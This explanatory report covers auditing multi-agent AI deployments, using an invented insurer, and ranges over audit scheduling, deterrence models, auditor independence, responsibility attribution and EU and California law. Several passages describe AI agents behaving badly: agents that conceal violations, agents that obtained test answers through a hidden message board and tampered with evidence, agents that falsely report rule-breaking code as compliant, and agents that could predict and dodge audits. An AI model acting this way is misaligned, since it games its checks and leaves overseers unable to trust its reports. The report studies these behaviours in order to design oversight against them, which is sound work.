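Auditing the first, second or third output lowers $J$ by 12, 14 or 9 respectively, so the scheduler chooses the second, Assessor's decision. In a chain, each reduction is the exposure built up by that point times the number of outputs still to come (4 × 3, 7 × 2 and 9 × 1), so a later audit covers more exposure but protects fewer outputs.

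For the letter, the same calculation gives 10 × 0 = 0, so the formula alone would never select the final output. Under a separate rule, BRA-Audit always audits the agent that produces the final result in the last round, and this audit counts toward the budget.

The audit gap raises the priority of neglected agents. If Triage had an audit gap of 2, its output would have a weight of 8, and auditing that output would lower $J$ by 24, compared with 22 for auditing Assessor's decision.

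Choosing audit points one at a time can go wrong when information travels by two routes. Suppose one output feeds two others, and both feed a fourth. With audit gaps of 1, auditing either middle output lowers $J$ by 2, because the first output still reaches the fourth by the other route. Auditing both lowers $J$ by 8, which is more than the two separate reductions combined, so a rule that evaluates outputs individually underestimates the benefit of auditing the pair.

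### What the BRA-Audit tests found

The main test used AgentsNet, a benchmark in which 4, 8 or 16 agents send messages across a network to solve problems such as electing a leader. Wang and colleagues told a fifth of the agents to spread false claims and corrupted results.

| Condition | Score | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no audit | 0.82 | 26.7 |
| Attack, no audit | 0.44 | 39.5 |
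| Attack, BRA-Audit | 0.82 | 54.5 |
| Attack, PeerGuard (agents inspect one another every round) | 0.84 | 65.8 |
| Attack, debate (agents discuss their answers repeatedly) | 0.87 | 76.1 |

BRA-Audit restored the score. It used 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and 28% fewer than debate, though both scored somewhat higher. It still used about twice as many tokens as the agents used with no attack and no audit.

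The comparison with random inspection is more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the method. On two other benchmarks, Wang and colleagues inspected 40% of the outputs, chosen either at random or with BRA-Audit.

| Condition | Logic problems | Research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no audit | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Attack, random 40% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Attack, BRA-Audit 40% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Attack, every output | 0.89 | 0.90 |

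Random inspection achieved about 91% of BRA-Audit's improvement on the logic problems and 85% on the research tasks. The difference on the logic problems is six questions out of 150, which could partly be luck. Inspecting every output used 38% more tokens than BRA-Audit on the logic problems and 22% more on the research tasks, where it scored no higher.

Inspecting fewer outputs leads to more rework. On the logic problems, inspecting 20% of outputs instead of all of them cut the tokens used for auditing from 5,570 to 740 per problem, but raised those used for rework from 940 to 2,840.

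### Links that the schedule misses

BRA-Audit needs a graph of which outputs depend on which, and it places its audit points before each round using the graph from the previous round. It can therefore miss a new link. If Triage at the invented insurer begins sending small claims straight to Payments, an audit point at Assessor's decision will miss all of those claims in the first round. The link is added to the graph afterwards if the logs record it. A hidden channel, such as the message board in OpenAI's package repository, might never be added.

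The schedule is also predictable, because anyone with the graph and the record of past audits, possibly including an agent, can calculate where the next inspections will fall. Wang and colleagues told their corrupt agents to make the task fail, but did not test agents told to avoid the auditor.

An auditor can reduce both problems by reserving part of the budget for calls chosen at random from the complete logs, whether or not the graph includes them. Nobody seems to have tested such a mixture, but the strong results for random inspection suggest that it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

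### When random audits deter violations

Random inspection might also discourage violations if the agents take the chance of an audit into account. Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, an agent chooses whether to do a task in an authorised or unauthorised way and, if unauthorised, how much to conceal.

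Let $g$ be what the agent gains from a violation, $c$ the cost of concealing it, $q$ the chance that an audit still detects it after concealment, and $s$ the sanction. The violation doesn't pay if the probability of an audit is at least

$$\frac{g - c}{q\,s}$$

for every form of concealment open to the agent. Suppose that $g$ is 10 points of training reward and $s$ is 1,000. Without concealment, an audit detects the violation 80% of the time. For a cost of 4 points, the agent can cut that to 10%.

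| Probability of an audit | What the agent does | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Violates openly | 0.4% |
| 2% | Violates and conceals | 0.2% |
| Above 6% | Follows the rules | None to catch |

Quadrupling the audit rate from 0.5% to 2% halves the share of violations caught. An organisation that saw only this falling share might wrongly conclude that its agents had improved or its auditors had got worse.

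Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions.

- Evidence of the violation survives concealment. If the agent in the example could erase all the evidence for 6 points, it would gain 4 points with no risk, and no sanction or audit rate would change that. If erasing cost 12 points, it wouldn't be worth doing.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit will take place. Rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable here, because an agent that learns it won't be audited can ignore the sanction.
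- The sanction can be larger than the reward for the task. If the worst outcome in the example were losing the 10 points, the formula would require an audit probability of 600%.

When the evidence can't be protected, the remaining options are to make violations less rewarding or concealment harder. One way to make violations less rewarding is to give an agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task legitimately.

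Gans and Holden apply the conditions to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. An agent earned credit only for a correct answer, and the worst sanction it expected was disqualification, so cheating was never worse than stopping. The test's design was also fixed in advance, which made it worth the agents' effort to investigate. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In this account, the condition on records was met, but the conditions on the sanction and the timing of the choice were not.

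Many agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had got them. OpenAI's grader did not check this. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical model of the attack, implies that adding such a check could have made things worse. If the agents could reach the records used for the check, they would have begun to benefit from tampering with them. Agents have more reason to attack an audit's evidence when the audit is more credible.

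Companies that buy their models can use only part of this. Gans and Holden assume that the provider writes the agent's training objective, including its sanctions. The hypothetical insurer can't do that, and telling Assessor that it will lose 1,000 points may have no effect on what it does. But the insurer can choose at random which interactions to inspect, keep the choice secret, and store the logs where no agent can change them.

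An auditor also shouldn't rely on the agents' own reports to choose what to inspect. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a rule that inspects the factors a model reports as most important to its decision. In a hiring example with five factors, a rational model reports that none of them mattered, because any other report invites an inspection. Adding a bonus for each factor reported leads the model to exaggerate the importance of factors that had no influence. By the same logic, inspecting only the claims that Assessor marks as doubtful gives Assessor a reason to mark fewer.

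Such reports can be false even when nobody uses them to choose inspections. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents could cheat on programming tasks by tailoring their code to the tests or editing the test file. In 22% of reports, the agent described rule-breaking code as compliant.

### Grading the auditor's independence

Even a well-chosen inspection can fail if the inspector depends on the system under audit. An auditor agent built on the same model as Reader might misread the same invoices, and an outside firm may have only logs that the insurer can edit to examine. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

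| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools, safety filters and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | A different model version, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the operator or provider controls |
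| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records that outsiders have witnessed, so later changes are detectable |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, a separate source of data, and fixed checks that anyone can rerun | Records from hardware that can prove which code produced them |

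The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor that uses the audited company's model to read the agents' own reports therefore gets 0. If either side won't disclose what technology it uses, the middle grade can't exceed 1. AI agents may collect evidence, but a named person has to sign the conclusion and have the authority to withhold it.

Suppose the invented insurer's internal audit team uses a model from another supplier, with separate tools, to read ordinary logs. This arrangement would score 1, 2 and 1, for an overall grade of 1. To check payments, the team could add a short script that compares the amounts Assessor approved with the bank's records. The script shares no model with the agents, but it would repeat their errors if it took the payment amounts from Payments' log instead of the bank.

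The lowest grade shows where an audit is weakest, but audits with the same grade can be very different. In a numerical model that Ghanem and Al-Bander built from these grades, the worst-case detection rate for grade 1 ranges from 0% to 51.6%. A report should therefore give all three numbers.

### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a conventional internal audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The audit is done by an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family to check ordinary logs. The figure depends on three values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured, and they stress that it isn't evidence about any deployed agent.

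1. Each of the two agents misses 10% of faults.
2. Of those misses, 90% have a cause that affects both agents. Both therefore miss 9% of all faults for a shared reason, and each misses about 1.1% of the rest independently.
3. The team reports 60% of the faults that the second agent finds.

Given that the first agent has missed a fault, the chance that the audit finds and reports it is

$$0.6 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.011^2}{0.10}\right) \approx 0.6 \times 0.099 \approx 0.059.$$

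Varying the shared proportion from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80% gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults that the human auditors find themselves, so it isn't a forecast for a real audit department.

The 5.9% applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the model, such as a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The other two are an operator rewriting the log and secret coordination between the agent and its auditor. The model assumes ordinary logs can't reveal either, so the detection rate for both is zero whatever the other values are.

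If the insurer's team switched to a second agent with a different supplier and tools, the model's figure for the first two kinds would rise from 5.9% to about 30.5%. Hiring an outside firm that used the original model family would raise it only to 8.9%. This is a reasonable argument for changing the auditor's technology before paying for a new auditor, but the size of the advantage depends on how much the errors of different suppliers' models overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander took their value for this overlap from a study of nine AI judges from seven model families. The nine carried about as much information as two independent judges, according to the effective-number formula used for runs that share memory. The judges in that study scored generated text, and nobody has shown that auditors' errors overlap to the same degree.

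### Stating what each record covers

A record that cannot be forged can still leave out important content. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those, the company's tool stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. A digital signature on such a reading would be valid but would prove only what the first part of the page contained.

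They therefore ask for a statement of scope with every record that a conclusion depends on. The statement covers whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. If a record has no such statement, the auditor may use it only for what it directly shows, however secure it is.

For a conclusion about the invented insurer's payments in March, the statement might read:

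| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Completion | The log has no entries for four hours on March 12, when the logging service was down |
| Population | All instructions that Payments sent to the bank in March |
| Exclusions | Test claims, because they moved no money |

The auditor could then conclude that a person had approved every logged payment above $10,000, but would need the bank's own records to conclude the same about the four missing hours.

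The same discipline applies to inspections made while the agents run. If the insurer inspects 40% of outputs, the report should say how it chose them, which links were in the graph at the time, and how much of the remaining work the auditor agent read before reaching each audit point. If someone has measured the auditor agent's performance, Ghanem and Al-Bander want its detection and false-alarm rates reported together, because an agent that flags every claim would detect every fault.

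## When the agents belong to different organisations

Until now the invented insurer has owned all eight of its agents. Suppose an outside firm runs Fraud. The agents make the same calls as before, so Triage, Assessor and Fraud still form a call group and need testing together. But the insurer's auditor can look inside only Triage and Assessor.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, such as a marketplace's terms. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and nobody can set rules for all of them.

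The tiers describe what the deploying organisation can control. Auditors usually get their powers from whoever hired them, so the tiers also limit what an auditor can do:

| Tier | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can demand | What the client can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Every agent, log and shared store | Anything the organisation holds | Any agent or link |
| Federated | The client's agents, and whatever the members log jointly | What the shared agreement grants, such as joint tests or incident reports | Its own agents, and the common rules if the other members agree |
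| Open | The client's agents, and the messages they exchange with outsiders | Nothing from strangers | Its own agents' permissions, and whom they deal with |

An "organisation" in this scheme can be a division or a team, if it has its own authority and interests. Two departments of one company can therefore be in the federated tier.

A deployment can stay in the first tier even if it uses a supplier. When a vendor runs an agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. Fraud's tier depends on who decides how it behaves. If the firm runs Fraud to the insurer's specification and changes it on request, governance is arguably singular. If the firm sells the same fraud check to 20 insurers and writes the instructions itself, governance is federated. The examples below assume the second arrangement.

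### When a customer brings an agent

Companies can also misjudge the tier of a system they built to deal with people. Reid and colleagues warn that if a customer or supplier uses their own agent, the system gains a member that the company doesn't control. It can then fail in ways that belong to the federated or open tier.

At the invented insurer, Messages has passed disputed claims to Assessor since week six. If a customer's AI assistant writes the dispute, work can loop from Assessor through Payments, Messages and the assistant, then back to Assessor. The assistant might try different wordings until it gets a second payment, and a test using old letters from people wouldn't show this. A customer who has logged in, accepted the insurer's terms and can be relied on to keep to them is in the federated tier, while an anonymous correspondent is in the open tier.

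Asking customers to declare their agents won't reliably reveal them, because nobody can enforce the rule and capable agents increasingly solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. It is safer to assume that some customers are agents and to include a simulated customer agent in the tests. The results will depend on how well the auditor guesses what customers' agents are like, so Reid and colleagues consider such simulations less valid than joint tests with the real counterparties.

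### Auditing a unit with a closed part

An auditor who can't open Fraud still has five options, and can combine them.

The insurer can negotiate access by contract, and it has the most leverage before it signs. It could ask to inspect Fraud's instructions, model version and logs for its own claims, and to be given advance notice of changes. Notice is particularly valuable because a new version of Fraud should trigger a re-audit, and the insurer may have no other way to learn of it. The firm has good reasons to refuse some requests, since its records may contain other insurers' data and its methods are its product.

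Shared logs require less trust between organisations. Reid and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a common identity system lets an investigator join the records into one trail. Signing commits an organisation to its account, though it doesn't prove that the actions happened. The organisations also need to agree on definitions, because a field called "authorised" can mean different things to each of them, even in a fixed message format.

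The auditor can test Fraud from outside by sending it claims with known faults. Suppose 300 test invoices each list one item twice, and Fraud misses 30 of them. Its miss rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The result applies only to the version tested, and it doesn't show why Fraud missed those invoices.

A fourth option is to state an assumption at the edge of the unit and work out how wrong it could be. In the earlier boundary test, 3% of the invented insurer's payments were wrong normally, and 15% were wrong when test software made Fraud's answer confirm a bad total. That test doesn't require opening Fraud, because the software changes the answer after Fraud has sent it. If Fraud wrongly confirms the total in a share $q$ of claims, the expected rate of wrong payments is roughly

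$$3\% + 12\% \times q.$$

The rate stays below 5% as long as $q$ is below one in six. Using the top of the test's confidence interval, an effect of 17.5 points instead of 12, lowers the limit to about 11%. If one claim in 20 lists an item twice and Fraud misses a tenth of those, $q$ is only 0.5%, so the assumption has plenty of room. (The 3% may already include some of Fraud's mistakes, which makes the estimate slightly too high.)

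Finally, the auditor can refuse to conclude. This option should apply to particular questions, since losing access to one agent rarely makes every question unanswerable:

| Question about the invented insurer | Evidence available without opening Fraud | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Do claims leave the call group within two days? | The times of calls in the insurer's own logs | A firm answer |
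| Are fewer than 5% of payments wrong? | The boundary test and the outside test | An answer that depends on a stated assumption |
| Why does Fraud query some claims twice? | Fraud's messages to Assessor | Possible explanations |
| Does the firm use the insurer's customer data for other clients? | None | No conclusion |

### From a finding to an agent and its owner

Suppose the audit finds that the group pays for duplicate items too often. Before anyone can fix this, someone has to work out which agent caused it and who is responsible for that agent.

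Reid and colleagues treat tracing an agent to its owner and finding the agent that caused an outcome as separate problems. Tracing fails when agents share a login, when one agent serves several parties without recording which one it is acting for, or when nobody linked the agent to an owner. Existing identity standards can fix all three, at least within one organisation. Finding the agent that caused the outcome is harder. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete without making the decisive step obvious, and in some cases there is no decisive step.

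Automated methods often miss the decisive step even when there is one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark, tested how often language models name the right agent and step. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give that study's best scores as 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. When they ran the study's three methods on a different language model, the best score for the agent barely changed, at 51.1%, but the best score for the step rose to 33.7%.

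The benchmark has only 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from a system called Magentic-One (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). Human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels from experiments. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. This is firmer evidence of a cause than an expert's reading of a log. The tests in *BLADE* (2026) are also closer to an auditor's situation, because the methods aren't given the right answer to the task and the researchers removed any data that would reveal where the error was inserted.

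However, both benchmarks attribute each failure to one agent, and several can be responsible. An inserted error may have caused a failure that another agent had a duty to prevent. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the failure was attributed to a different agent.

### How Audita assigns responsibility

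Du and Chen built Audita for incidents in which several parties have reason to blame one another. They have in mind factories where AI systems command robots, but the method applies to any recorded messages. It works in six steps.

1. Each agent signs its messages. A message names the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect its author intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches, and all the parties hold a copy of the seal, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed.
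2. Someone defines the bad outcome as a condition that a computer can check, such as a payment larger than the correct total. Audita then follows the citations back from that outcome.
3. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. If Assessor cancelled an approval before Payments acted on it, for example, that approval can't have caused the payment.
4. It grades the remaining messages by asking what would have had to be different. The method looks for a smallest set of messages, $X^*$, that would have prevented the outcome if changed, while holding another set, $W^*$, as it was. The grade is

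$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|},$$

and each party receives the highest grade that any of its messages earns. A required message that nobody sent also counts.

5. It replays the incident with the supposed cause changed. If the risk of the bad outcome doesn't fall by a margin set in advance, Audita doesn't report that cause.
6. It reports each party's duties, whether the party breached them, whether its conduct made a difference, and what harm followed. These are the elements of negligence in law. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and its conduct was a cause.

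Suppose the invented insurer overpays a claim by $900 because the customer's invoice lists an item twice. Fraud's contract requires it to report repeated items, and Assessor's instructions require it to compare the items on the invoice. Neither agent does its check, though either check would have prevented the overpayment.

| Agent | Owner | Breach of duty | Grade | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
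| Reader | Insurer | No, it copied the invoice correctly | 1 | Involved, but only passed on what it received |
| Fraud | Outside firm | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Assessor | Insurer | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Messages | Insurer | No | 0 | Not involved |

The grades don't add up to one because they aren't shares of the $900. Fraud and Assessor each get 1 because a change by either alone would have prevented the overpayment. If two agents had each sent a false total that was enough by itself to cause the overpayment, preventing it would have meant changing both messages, and each agent would get ½.

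Audita also limits what the outside firm could gain by destroying evidence. Deleting Fraud's answer after the recorder had sealed it wouldn't clear the firm, because Fraud's grade would become a range, perhaps from 0 to 1, and the report would list Fraud as the author of the missing message.

### What the Audita tests found

In the first test, a team of language-model agents solved school maths problems, some with deliberately introduced faults. The second test used simulated robot incidents, with structures based on 42 public accident reports. The table shows the total gap between each method's grades and the correct ones, so zero is perfect.

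| Method | Maths problems | Robot incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values (each agent's average contribution) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.159 or 0.170, depending on the version | 0.000 |

Du and Chen emphasise that Audita's error on the maths problems is about two-thirds lower than the language model's, but the language model is the weakest of the three methods they compare it with. The better version of Audita has 29% less error than Shapley values, but Shapley values did better on the smallest model tested. The grades treated as correct also come from the theory of responsibility that Audita uses. A method that names one culprit necessarily scores lower when there are two under that theory, as there were in 138 of the 145 failures on maths problems. Audita's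 perfect score on robot incidents mainly shows that the software applies its own definition correctly.

In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed no one, but the language models blamed someone every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". Auditors should therefore be wary of asking a language model who caused a failure, especially when the answer will be used in a dispute between companies.

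Forged messages made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 attempts on unsigned logs, but in none on signed logs. In another 600 incidents, attackers with valid signatures arranged events so that an innocent agent actually was a cause of the harm. Audita rated that agent as fully involved but never as culpable, because it had breached no duty.

The verdict depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. At the invented insurer, the verdict on Fraud could therefore depend as much on the wording of its contract as on what it did.

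Audita would also be difficult to use in that deployment. Exact replay requires fixed copies of the models, but the firm probably runs Fraud on a service that the auditor can't freeze, so the replays would give only statistical evidence. The method can't detect influence outside the record, so the insurer would also have to record what passes through the Thresholds note. In a test that moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't assign any wrongly. The computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause, and Audita can handle about eight within a second. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than any of the three language-model methods. Du and Chen haven't tried it on physical robots or on a system in commercial use.

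### When no agent was at fault

Suppose Fraud marks a claim "cleared", which the outside firm defines as "no match with known fraud". Assessor has instructions to treat a cleared invoice as checked. The insurer then pays for a duplicate item, although both agents did what their owners asked. Audita would report that both agents were involved but that neither was culpable.

Better rules would fix this gap, but they can't fix every case. Du and Chen prove that if agents can follow all their rules and still make honest mistakes, no standard based only on their records can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

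Reid and colleagues cite a larger example from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in local markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, but each one responded to the others' prices, and no single decision produced the increase. Although they weren't language models, the problem of attribution is the same. Reid and colleagues conclude that harm of this kind can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

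*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim about people and AI agents who act together, which it models as a "human-agent collective". It presents a proof that, once the agents' combined autonomy exceeds a threshold, no one can trace accountability to individuals in the traditional way. Better logs, explanations or audits can't restore this accountability unless someone also reduces the agents' autonomy. The paper proposes a measure of how much responsibility can't be assigned to anyone, called the accountability residual.

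The theorem depends on the paper's definitions of autonomy and accountability, and the paper used no external datasets, so it is an open question which real deployments exceed the threshold. The theorem also allows for shared responsibility, which the paper recommends above the threshold. For an auditor, it is mainly a reason not to promise that more logging will always identify a culprit. But an article on AIhub warns that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

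Companies can avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance who answers for what. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its use, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a decisive agent afterwards. In the "cleared" example, the finding could go to whoever manages the contract with Fraud's operator, since only that person can get both companies to agree on a definition. If the call group has no such owner, the auditor should report that as a separate finding.

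### What the law takes as its unit

The law mostly assigns duties to companies according to their relationship to an AI system. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, which use it. The outside firm would be the provider of the Fraud agent and the insurer its deployer. The insurer could also be the provider of its own seven agents. These roles don't settle whether the eight agents are one system or several.

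An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Du and Chen's statement that the duty to keep records for these systems is already in force is therefore out of date.

Article 73 of the Act covers the reporting of serious incidents. In January, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argued in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026) that the European Commission's draft guidelines on the article assumed a single system at fault and a single event, so a gradual harm from many interactions might never count as reportable. They wanted the guidelines to mention interactions between systems explicitly, and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report incidents. Their criticism applies to the draft, so a company with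 reporting duties should check whether it still holds for the Commission's current text.

Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan argues that this law and the EU's both assume one identifiable system that a person chose to use. In her example, one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. If an agent picked the others while the task was running, no person chose that combination.

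She finds problems with three existing legal doctrines. Product liability for components assumes that someone selected the parts in advance. An employer's liability for its workers requires a principal who authorised the action. Joint liability could cover several companies at once, but a court would need to know what each contributed, and most systems don't record enough to show that.

Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence. But her own description of the law suggests that all three do, since each developed or used one of the systems. The law removes only that defence and doesn't settle how the companies divide the cost, which courts already have to decide when several parties cause an accident. Her argument about evidence is harder to answer, because no rule for dividing fault works if nobody can reconstruct the handoffs. That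 argument is weaker for the invented insurer, where people chose the outside firm and signed a contract with it.

Her proposed remedies are compulsory logs of every handoff between agents, a standard way to trace each agent to its developer, and explicit rules on who pays, for which she offers three options. Under joint and several liability, a customer who lost money through the invented insurer's agents could recover all of it from either company, and the two companies would then divide the bill. Proportional fault would require a percentage for each company, which Audita's grades don't provide. Under the third rule, courts would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent was mainly responsible unless that developer proved otherwise. The insurer built the agents that call Fraud, so it would probably have to prove that the outside firm was at fault, using records that the firm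 may hold.
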